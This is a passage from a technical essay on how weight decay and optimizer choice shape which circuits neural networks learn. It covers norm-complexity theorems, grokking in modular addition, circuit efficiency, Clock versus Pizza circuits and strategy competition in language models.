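w₁² + w₂² = (|w₁| − |w₂|)² + 2|w₁w₂|,

so the least squared norm for a product c is 2|c|, which requires two weights of equal size. A squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product. The same holds for a path through a ReLU unit, where the two factors are the weight leading in and the weight leading out.

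An absolute-value penalty tends to switch weak paths off completely. For example, if two inputs have the values 2 and 1 and the required output is 4, the products along the two paths must satisfy 2p₁ + p₂ = 4. A squared penalty on the products would be lowest at p₁ = 1.6 and p₂ = 0.8, which uses both paths. The absolute-value penalty is lowest at p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 0, where it totals 2, compared with 2.4 at the squared penalty's minimum.

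*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extended this to any number of factors. For D weights in a row whose product is c, the smallest possible average of their squares is |c|^(2/D), which favours few paths more strongly as D grows. With three weights in a row and a product of 4, the smallest sum of squares is about 7.6. Splitting the 4 evenly between two such paths raises it to about 9.5. With two weights in a row, the smallest sum is 8 whether or not the 4 is split.

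Kolb and colleagues used this to train sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. They replaced every weight with a product of D factors, trained the factors with weight decay, and multiplied them back together. They proved that this method has the same minima as training the original network with the sparser penalty. Whether gradient descent reached a sparse minimum depended on the learning rate. One small network trained at too low a rate did not become sparse, although it was as accurate as one trained at a higher rate that had 99.4% of its weights at zero.

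The preference for few paths also depends on the optimizer. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended Lyu and Li's theorem to a family of training algorithms and found that each one increases the margin relative to its own measure of weight size. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, did the same for two optimizers commonly used to train language models. Adam's measure is the size of the largest single weight, and Muon's is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Their proofs assume that the direction of the weights converges, and they cover only smooth networks, which excludes those with the ordinary ReLU.

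Measuring weights by the largest one can reverse the preference for few paths. If a single path of two weights has a product of 4, its largest weight is at least 2. If 100 identical paths add up to the same total, each has a product of only 0.04, and no weight has to exceed 0.2. Adam's implicit bias would therefore favour spreading the total over all 100 paths. Gronich and Vardi also cite a result by Xie and Li (2024), which suggests that the weight decay in AdamW, a version of Adam, caps the largest weight. So a theorem about sums of squares doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with AdamW.

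### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

In one simple kind of network, the smallest norm has an exact logical meaning. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) analysed two-layer networks whose inputs are bits and whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit computes an AND of some inputs or their negations, and the output unit computes the OR of the results.

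In a network for the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", one hidden unit has the weights 1, 1, 0 and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Another has the weights 0, 0, −1 and a bias of 1, so it outputs 1 only if x₃ is 0. The formula is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call a disjunctive normal form. It has three literals, meaning appearances of an input or its negation, and the first layer has three non-zero weights, each 1 or −1, so its squared norm is also three. In general, the least squared norm of the first layer is the number of literals in the shortest formula of this kind for the function or its negation.

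This literal count can differ enormously from both circuit size and program length. The parity of k bits needs k × 2^(k−1) literals, which is 32 for four bits and about 16 billion for 30. Yet 29 XOR gates or a one-line program can compute the parity of 30 bits.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train these networks, because their weights cannot change by small amounts. Mingard used a sampler that makes random changes and tends to keep those that lower the training error or the norm. Weight decay multiplies the probability that the sampler ends at a given function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the number of literals in the function's shortest formula. On seven-bit inputs with the parity of four bits as the target, the sampler with weight decay got every test example right, and its first layer contained exactly the eight ANDs of the shortest formula. Weight decay stopped helping for parities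 of more than four bits, whose shortest formulas are much longer.

A greedy search that changed one weight at a time gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the sampler. But both methods can evaluate the norm of a proposed change directly, while gradient descent uses only the local slope. Finding the shortest formula is also NP-hard, so no known method can find the smallest norm efficiently for every function.

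### Residual networks and circuits

A deeper network can reuse one unit's output in many later units, so it can often compute a function with far fewer weights than a two-layer network needs. Jacot (2026) proved in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that, for residual networks with ReLU units, a suitable weight norm measures the size of a Boolean circuit, up to squaring.

A circuit can only approximate a function f whose outputs are real numbers. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute f to within a typical error of ε. Jacot classifies functions by how fast this number grows as the error shrinks:

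C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ).

If γ is 3, halving the error takes up to eight times as many gates. Jacot calls the regime where γ is greater than 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo". The Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random samples, and the number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/ε², which corresponds to a γ of 2.

In this regime, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. Complexity here means c^(1/γ) for the smallest c that works. The proof approximates the sum by sampling from the functions, using many rough circuits and a few accurate ones. When γ exceeds 2, the accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the extra sampling adds little to the total. Jacot estimates γ at about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their test loss falls as the training data grow. The estimate relies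 on a formula for squared error that may not carry over exactly to language.

The theorem does not use the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. It uses a weighted sum of absolute values, roughly

R = Σ |wᵢ| × sᵢ,

where sᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to a change in weight i. The rigorous version replaces sᵢ with bounds on how large the signals entering each layer can be and how much the later layers can amplify them.

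The first half of the theorem turns a network into a circuit by pruning. Suppose we delete connections at random, keeping each with probability proportional to |wᵢ| × sᵢ, and scale up the remaining ones so that the average output stays the same. Then about (R/ε)² connections are enough for an error of ε. For example, a network with R = 5 can be pruned to about 2,500 connections with an error of 0.1, whether it started with a hundred thousand or a billion. A modest number of gates can carry out the multiplication and addition for each remaining connection. This sketch assumes that the output responds linearly to each weight, and Jacot's full proof needs the result about sums to handle the general case.

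The second half turns circuits into a network. It assumes that f has circuits of increasing accuracy and that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. Jacot writes f as a rough approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections, each computed by one circuit on a grid of points. The network finds the grid points around its input, runs the circuit on each and averages the results. To imitate the gates with continuous values, it uses the minimum of two inputs for AND, the maximum for OR and a change of sign for NOT.

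Going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. If 1,000 gates are enough, the network with the smallest R is guaranteed to correspond to a circuit of at most about a million gates, ignoring constants and small corrections to the exponents. Jacot suggests the gap may be this large only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate values. In the second half, serial depth also increases the gate count, so 100 gates in a single layer count as 100, but 100 gates in a chain count as 1,000. Jacot thinks this increase is probably an artefact of the proof.

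A small R does not make a function easy to learn. When the inputs are bits, Jacot's construction gives a network whose R is at most a constant times the gate count with this penalty for depth. In a tree of XOR gates, each layer has about half as many gates as the one before, so the penalty adds only a constant factor. A residual network with a small R can therefore compute the parity of a hidden subset of bits, although gradient descent often fails to learn this function.

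If pseudorandom functions are secure, no efficient training method can always find the smallest R. These functions have small circuits, so networks with a small R can compute them. By Jacot's bound on errors for new examples, any network with an equally small R that fitted enough examples would predict the function's other outputs well. An efficient method that always found such a network would therefore break the function's security.

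Jacot leaves the behaviour of gradient descent to future work, and expects the main difficulty to be proving that training escapes saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Jacot expects gradient descent to succeed when the circuit is a sum or composition of simple parts that gradient descent can learn separately. For compositions, this seems to require intermediate results that correlate with the final answer, as they do in the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues.

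### Looped networks and programs

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it halts. The network gains one blank position at every step, so it never runs out of working memory. Its weights have constant precision, meaning each is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

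For a computable function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem says that

the least value of ‖w‖²/δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights. A function whose shortest program has 2^20 bits, about a million, needs roughly 2^20/20, or 52,000, non-zero weights of size δ. The theorem also holds for the sum of absolute values and for higher powers, with the same power of δ. It has no counterpart for the largest weight, which stays below the fixed maximum however long the program is.

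To prove one direction, we write the network down as a program. If n weights are non-zero, deleting every unit that receives no input leaves matrices with at most about n rows and n columns. Recording the position of each non-zero weight then takes about log₂ n bits, and recording the values takes a number of bits proportional to the norm. Adding a fixed simulator for transformers gives a program of about n log₂ n bits. K(f) cannot exceed that length, so n must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

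For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the network's non-zero weights instead of their values. A 4-by-4 matrix with three non-zero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to store nine bits, or three bits per non-zero entry. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 1,000 non-zero entries stores about 11 bits per non-zero entry. Musat also adds a small circuit that steps through the matrix and reads out the pattern and a fixed set of weights that imitates a universal machine. The network copies the program into its working memory and runs it. For a long program, these additions are negligible compared with the stored pattern, but for a simple function they could make up most of the norm.

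The two theorems measure different quantities because a loop reuses its weights. In Jacot's residual networks, each weight is used in one multiplication per input, so a network with few important connections also performs few important operations. In a looped network, the same weight can be used in a billion multiplications, and Musat's norm is the same whether the program stops after ten steps or ten billion. Jacot's measure would count each repetition, because a network without loops needs a separate copy of the weights for every step. For example, unrolling the three-state loop for divisibility by 3 takes 16 copies of its rule for a 16-bit number and a million for a million-bit number.

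Parity shows how far the measures can differ:

| Network | What the least norm measures | Least norm for the parity of k bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, weights of −1, 0 or 1 | literals in the shortest OR of ANDs | k × 2^(k−1) |
| Residual, without loops | circuit size, up to squaring | at most a constant times k |
| Looped transformer, fixed precision | program length divided by its logarithm | a constant that doesn't grow with k |

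An ordinary language model falls between the last two rows. In a single pass it uses each weight once per token, but when it writes out its reasoning, it reads its own tokens back in and reuses the same weights for each new one. Musat describes this as a form of looping and expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program. For a model that reasons in text, a small norm would then suggest a short program, but the reasoning could still be very long.

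Musat's theorem, like Jacot's, concerns the network with the smallest norm, not the one that gradient descent reaches. Musat also proved that minimising the loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best possible program. This result holds only at the global minimum, for increasingly complex tasks and with a suitable penalty strength.

The result doesn't seem to extend to weight-space volume. Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. So even if small weights correspond to short programs, random weights need not favour short programs.

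### Training from an exact solution

Both theorems concern the smallest norm among networks that compute f, exactly in Musat's case and to within a chosen error in Jacot's. Weight decay adds the norm to the training loss, so a less accurate network with smaller weights can have the lower total. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. One language was aⁿbⁿ, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. They started training from weights that already solved the task almost perfectly, so gradient descent only had to preserve that solution.

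It drifted away on all three tasks they tried. The table gives the test loss as a percentage above the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Starting weights | No penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

These languages require counting, which may explain why shrinking the weights does harm. A unit that stores a count must multiply its old value by exactly 1 at every step. If weight decay lowers that factor to 0.99, a count of 100 falls to about 37 after 100 steps.

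The losses are small, and the penalty may have been too strong. Abudy and colleagues used only one strength, λ = 1, and one random seed for these runs. In five of the six runs with a penalty, the training loss also ended above the optimum, as expected when a penalty outweighs the data. A weaker penalty might have left the solutions closer to where they started.

Abudy and colleagues found the opposite problem when they replaced gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. On strings with two kinds of brackets, the squared penalty led to a network that fitted the training data 3.1% better than the true distribution does, but had a test loss 11.2% above the optimum. A penalty on description length kept the test loss at the optimum. On aⁿbⁿ, both penalties ended within about 0.1% of the optimum. They could not try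 the description-length penalty with gradient descent because the penalty has no gradient.

They argue that standard penalties fail because a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its digits. In their code, 1/10 has a short description, while the smaller number 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1,117/50,000. Musat's theorem rules this out by allowing only multiples of δ, so it is compatible with these experiments. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, which have no such fixed step. A floating-point weight of 0.001 has about as many significant digits as a weight of 1, so weight decay can make a weight a thousand times smaller without shortening its description.

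## When two circuits fit the same data, which one does training keep?

With weight decay and enough training data, training tends to keep the circuit that fits the data with smaller weights, even if gradient descent found a different one first. Most of the evidence comes from grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2021 in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. These networks first memorise the training examples and later develop a circuit that works out the answer, so researchers can track both circuits in one network.

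### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

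The circuit it ended up with places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The embedding, the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers, represents each number by its cosine and sine. That gives (−0.901, 0.434) for 3 and (0.623, −0.782) for 6. The attention heads and the layer of ReLU units after them then combine these values using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

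cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = −0.22

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.97

This is the point at 102.9°, two sevenths of a turn, which represents the number 2. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other candidates have negative scores.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore used five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, with 113 steps in a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

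Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They then measured how much the network relied on the circuit throughout training. Until epoch 1,400 the network memorised and hardly used the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400 the trigonometric circuit grew, although the loss on unseen pairs barely moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorising circuit faded and accuracy jumped. The sum of squared weights fell gradually while the new circuit formed and then sharply as the old one disappeared. Since the trigonometric circuit was already in place, the jump in accuracy came from removing the memorising one.

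### Output per unit of weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason for the switch. It calls a circuit more efficient if it produces equally strong output scores with a smaller weight norm. Even when a network gets every training example right, larger weights would still lower its loss, while weight decay shrinks them. If two circuits give the same answers on the training examples, the loss depends only on their combined strength. Weakening the inefficient circuit and strengthening the efficient one by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged and reduces the norm. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

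A short calculation shows how far this shift goes. Suppose circuit i has strength wᵢ and needs a norm of Pᵢ to reach a strength of 1. Varma and colleagues assume that multiplying the circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so the squared norm at strength wᵢ is

wᵢ^(2/κ) × Pᵢ².

If κ is 2 or more, this penalty grows no faster than the strength, and the total is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength. If κ is below 2, extra strength adds more to the penalty in a strong circuit than in a weak one, so every circuit keeps a share of the strength proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In Varma and colleagues' simulation, κ was 1.2, the generalising circuit had a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. The exponent is then −3, so at the optimum the generalising circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one. In a plain ReLU network κ is the number of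 layers, which would favour keeping a single circuit, but they left open which case applies in practice.

In the simulation, grokking appeared only when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When both circuits learned equally fast, the loss on unseen examples fell along with the training loss. The generalising circuit never grew when it was the less efficient one.

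### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to change with almost every new example, so the norm it needs should rise with the number of training examples, D. A circuit that really adds gets new examples right without any change, so its norm should stay the same. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper. The two norms therefore cross at some critical dataset size, where

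P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

For instance, if memorising required a squared norm of 2 per example and the trigonometric circuit required 2,000 in total, the two would require the same norm at 1,000 examples. Weight decay affects both circuits alike, so changing its strength should change how quickly the network settles but not that crossing point.

Varma and colleagues tested the two norms separately on addition modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. As predicted, the norm needed for a given output rose with the training set size D in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. The norm also varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm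 than the generalising ones.

The theory also predicts that grokking can run backwards. If a network that has already generalised continues training on fewer than D_crit examples, memorising becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking and observed it in experiments. Networks trained on all the pairs and then on only a small subset kept perfect accuracy on the subset, but their accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly 0%. They lost the general solution even though it still fit every example they were training on. The drop occurred over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves of accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Most of nine further tasks showed a similar pattern.

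Near D_crit, training might also settle on a mixture of the two circuits that gives middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended that way. Many more stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One run stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit that took longer to learn.

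These runs also revealed a problem with the idea of a single critical dataset size, D_crit. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% accuracy. Networks that had already generalised still had 70% accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples. If weight norm alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues therefore call D_crit oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds.

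In this experiment, learnability determines which circuit appears first, and weight norm largely determines which one lasts. Execution cost does not explain the switch from memorising to adding, because both circuits sit in the same transformer and an answer takes just as long before the switch as after it. Jacot's theorem suggests that a circuit with a small norm may also be small, but a smaller circuit saves no time in this network.

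### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is that it relies on weight decay, because some networks grok without it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked, and its weight norm rose throughout. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction with the Adam optimizer.

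A rising norm doesn't by itself refute the efficiency account, which concerns output per unit of norm. Lyu and Li show that gradient descent tends to increase this kind of ratio even while the norm grows, and Varma and colleagues suggest that such a built-in bias could take the place of weight decay. But Lyu and Li's theorem covers losses that keep falling as the scores grow. Kumar and colleagues used squared error, which larger outputs no longer reduce once they match the labels, so their result is harder to explain this way.

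Their own explanation is about features, the intermediate quantities a network computes from its input. If a network's outputs are scaled up by a large factor, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training examples. The features then stay almost as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Researchers call this the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, where the features themselves change.

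Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a network learning the square of one hidden weighted sum of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constant factors. When the training set is between those sizes, a lazy network, whose features barely change at first, fits the training examples using features badly suited to the task and does poorly on new examples. Later, it aligns its weights with the hidden sum and generalises. Increasing the output scale lengthened the delay before generalisation, and decreasing it removed grokking. The same adjustment worked on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

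This helps explain why memorising comes first, which Varma and colleagues had left as an open problem. Large starting weights also make a network lazy, which gives another reason why they go with long delays. The two accounts can be partly combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards smaller-norm weights that still fit the data. It notes that without weight decay the transition tends to be much later and less sharp.

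Weight decay may also matter because it prevents rounding errors. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that networks like these can keep lowering their loss merely by scaling up their outputs, until rounding errors stop any further learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by stopping that scaling, so a failure to grok without it would be weak evidence about which circuit the network would have kept without the rounding errors.

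Too much weight decay also prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), the share of networks with about 12,000 parameters that grokked addition modulo 10 was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Without weight decay, a general solution may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised and then, after very long training, lost their accuracy on unseen examples. Their training set had not changed, so this isn't ungrokking, and the efficiency account doesn't predict it.

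### Holding the norm fixed

Several experiments in 2026 changed the weight norm directly instead of observing it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 without constraining the norm, and recorded a norm of 54.6 when the network grokked. They then repeated the training, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

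| Norm, relative to the free run | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at all four values, so grokking did not require a particular norm. Up to about 1.25 times the free value, the delay grew as e^(αρ), where ρ is the relative norm and α is about 7.5, so each extra 15% of norm roughly tripled the delay. In an earlier experiment limited to 20,000 steps, the highest norm had seemed to prevent grokking. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

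These results fit the efficiency explanation better than the norm-threshold explanation. Even at a fixed total norm, a network can lower its loss by moving weight from the memorising circuit to one that produces more output for the same norm. The effect depends on the architecture, though. A one-layer attention model followed the same kind of law with an exponent twice as large, but adding layer normalisation mostly removed the relationship, because it rescales the signals inside the network regardless of the weights' size.

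### Giving the network a head start

If the delay is the time gradient descent needs to find suitable features, supplying those features should shorten it. Howe tested this on addition modulo 97 in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026). He added a term to the loss that pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group, and varied only how he formed the groups. He added more groupings in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026). The table shows how many runs generalised within 50,000 epochs.

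| What the examples in a group share | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| no added term | 10 of 10 |
| the same sum, (a + b) mod 97 | 22 of 30 |
| the same difference, (a − b) mod 97 | 14 of 15 |
| the same two numbers in either order | 15 of 15 |
| similar sizes of a and of b | 1 of 15 |
| nothing (random groups) | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for addition but did little harm. It requires the same cosines and sines as the trigonometric circuit, combined differently. Grouping by size is just as orderly but requires different features, and it did about as much harm as random grouping. Pairing sums such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 doesn't reveal their answers, but it still made grokking 2.7 times faster.

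Grouping by sum worked better when Howe applied it for only the first 2,000 epochs than when he applied it throughout training. With early grouping, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed, compared with eight of ten at a median of 1.25 times with continuous grouping. Howe attributes the worse results to the weight norm, which the added term raised from about 50 to more than 100. Holding the norm at 45 removed the failures and made grokking 8.6 times faster.

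Howe also took the norm at each epoch from the runs grouped by sum and imposed it on runs without the added term. None of the 15 generalised. Their scores became so large that the networks were more than 99% confident on the training examples, which left almost no loss for further training to reduce. The runs with the added term generalised at the same high norms, so a high norm is a much greater obstacle when the right features are missing. Each extra 10 units of norm slowed plain training at least 31-fold, compared with 1.22-fold when the network had the head start. But at a norm of about 45, plain training was as fast as training with the head start, so most of the 8.6-fold speed-up came from the norm.

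Memorising doesn't always come first, either. Small networks learning subject-verb agreement in an artificial grammar generalised almost at once. Their median accuracy reached 90%, then fell to 73% with further training. Networks trained on small sparse parities also generalised without delay. In those cases the general rule was easier to learn than the individual examples.

The evidence best supports the efficiency account as an explanation of what happens after both circuits exist. With weight decay, memorising requires a larger weight norm as the data grow, adding does not, and removing data can bring memorisation back. No later experiment has overturned these findings. The stronger claims have less support, because grokking doesn't require explicit weight decay or a falling norm, the critical dataset size depends on where training starts, and the length of the delay depends on features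 as well as norm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds that the learning rule affects which version of the modular-addition circuit a network ends up with. Under Adam, changing the balance between each unit's gradient and its weight decay changed how many units the circuit used.

Most of this evidence comes from tiny networks and a task with two kinds of solution. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits, each responsible for part of the performance, that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. That would make a gradual change more likely than a sudden switch.

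### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that generalise perfectly don't all learn the same method of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the trigonometric circuit described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock, and found that some networks use a different circuit, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

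All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. The lines divide the circle into slices like those of a pizza. To find the right one, the network uses absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute exactly, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs together. If d is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer c are

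Clock: cos(d(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(d(a − b)/2)| × cos(d(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Modulo 7, both 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 equal 2, and the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre.

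A single Pizza circuit is therefore unreliable, and networks compensate by running several. In a network that added modulo 59, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, three circles for 91.4%, and the complete network for all of them. Keeping several imperfect circuits used more of the network than one perfect circuit would, at least in principle, but each extra copy corrected errors the others made. Which copies a network keeps depends partly on chance. Varma and colleagues note that the final frequencies are typically those that were strongest in the random starting weights.

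The architecture strongly influences the choice between Clock and Pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with an adjustable mix of ordinary attention and a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, since attention can multiply, while those with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy used circles, and among deeper networks the share was around a tenth.

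How different these circuits are depends on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Even if that is right, networks can implement the same abstract algorithm with different operations and weights.

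### Low-hanging fruit

A 2023 post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, gives a more general reason why networks keep several circuits. Suppose two solutions to a task reach the same loss. The first consists of two 10-parameter circuits, each of which lowers the loss on its own. The second is a single 20-parameter circuit that doesn't lower the loss until every parameter is right. Both solutions have 20 parameters, so parameter count doesn't distinguish them.

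Two 10-parameter circuits are much easier to find than one 20-parameter circuit. If each parameter had two possible values and a learner guessed at random, finding the two smaller circuits one after the other would take up to 2,048 tries (1,024 each), while finding the larger one could take 1,048,576. Gradient descent doesn't guess, but it benefits in a similar way when each part of a solution lowers the loss, as with the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues. The post concludes that training tends to find combinations of shallow circuits and rules of thumb, even where a simpler but indivisible algorithm exists.

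The post tests whether, as this idea implies, a network learns both of two comparable solutions even when one would be enough. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and both always indicated the same label, from 0 to 9. The network learned to recognize the digits and patterns at similar rates and added their scores. The researchers could disable the pattern circuit with almost no effect on the digit circuit by moving the trained weights in a suitable direction. This raised the full network's loss, so the pattern circuit was still contributing.

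Suppose each of two circuits recognises 90% of the images with certainty and guesses uniformly among ten labels on the rest. Each circuit's average loss is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of the images, and the loss of the combination is about 0.023. Adding a second circuit that looks redundant when judged by accuracy can therefore reduce the loss tenfold. Weight decay would have to be strong to outweigh that reduction.

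The experiment supports the claim that networks keep several useful circuits. It doesn't test the claim about the indivisible circuit, because both clues were about equally complex and the network could learn either one alone. In the post's modular-addition networks, circuits often formed in pairs or triples, whereas a simple greedy search should find them one at a time. The researchers had no explanation for this.

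The post compares its proposal to a preference for low serial depth, since circuits that are useful on their own can run in parallel. But a later circuit can build on the outputs of earlier ones, and after many such additions the result may be highly sequential. The redundant circuits in the image experiment also take up more of the network than one of them would, so training did not keep the total amount of computation low.

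### Competing strategies in language models

Language models also learn different methods for the same task. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies a task in which the model must work out the final order of a row of objects after a series of permutations, such as swaps. One method, the associative algorithm, combines steps into groups and then combines the groups. Another first computes the parity of the permutation, meaning whether the number of swaps is odd or even. For three objects, parity narrows the six possible orders to three. The model then works out the rest with a procedure like the associative algorithm.

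The researchers told these methods apart by copying part of the model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. A model using the parity method behaved much like one using the associative algorithm when the two inputs had the same parity, but differently when they did not. The parity method computes parity in a constant number of layers. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible orders, which lowers the loss by ln 2 even before the rest of the computation works. The low-hanging fruit account predicts this kind of partial step, but the model can take it only if it can learn parity, which small transformers trained on the final answer alone usually cannot.

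Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which a model first learned in context, using examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, and later came to rely on facts stored in its weights. With weight decay, the in-context ability remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this too, because a circuit that reads the context works for any number of examples, but they did not test the idea.

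*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats such choices as a trade-off between loss and complexity. For example, a model might train on sequences of flips from 16 coins, each with its own bias. A memorising predictor infers which of the 16 coins produced a sequence. A generalising predictor allows for any bias and estimates it from the flips. The memorising predictor does better on the training coins, but it must store every bias, so it becomes more complex as the number of coins grows.

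In several settings, transformers' behaviour shifted between these two kinds of predictor as task variety and the amount of training changed. A Bayesian model that weighed each predictor's loss against its complexity could account for the shifts. Greater task variety makes a memorising predictor more complex, much as memorising a larger training set requires a larger weight norm in modular addition. More training gives loss more weight relative to complexity, so a memorising predictor can replace a generalising one late in training, the reverse of grokking. This account describes the transformer's predictions and does not identify its circuits or measure their weights.

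## Does anything in training reward cheap execution?

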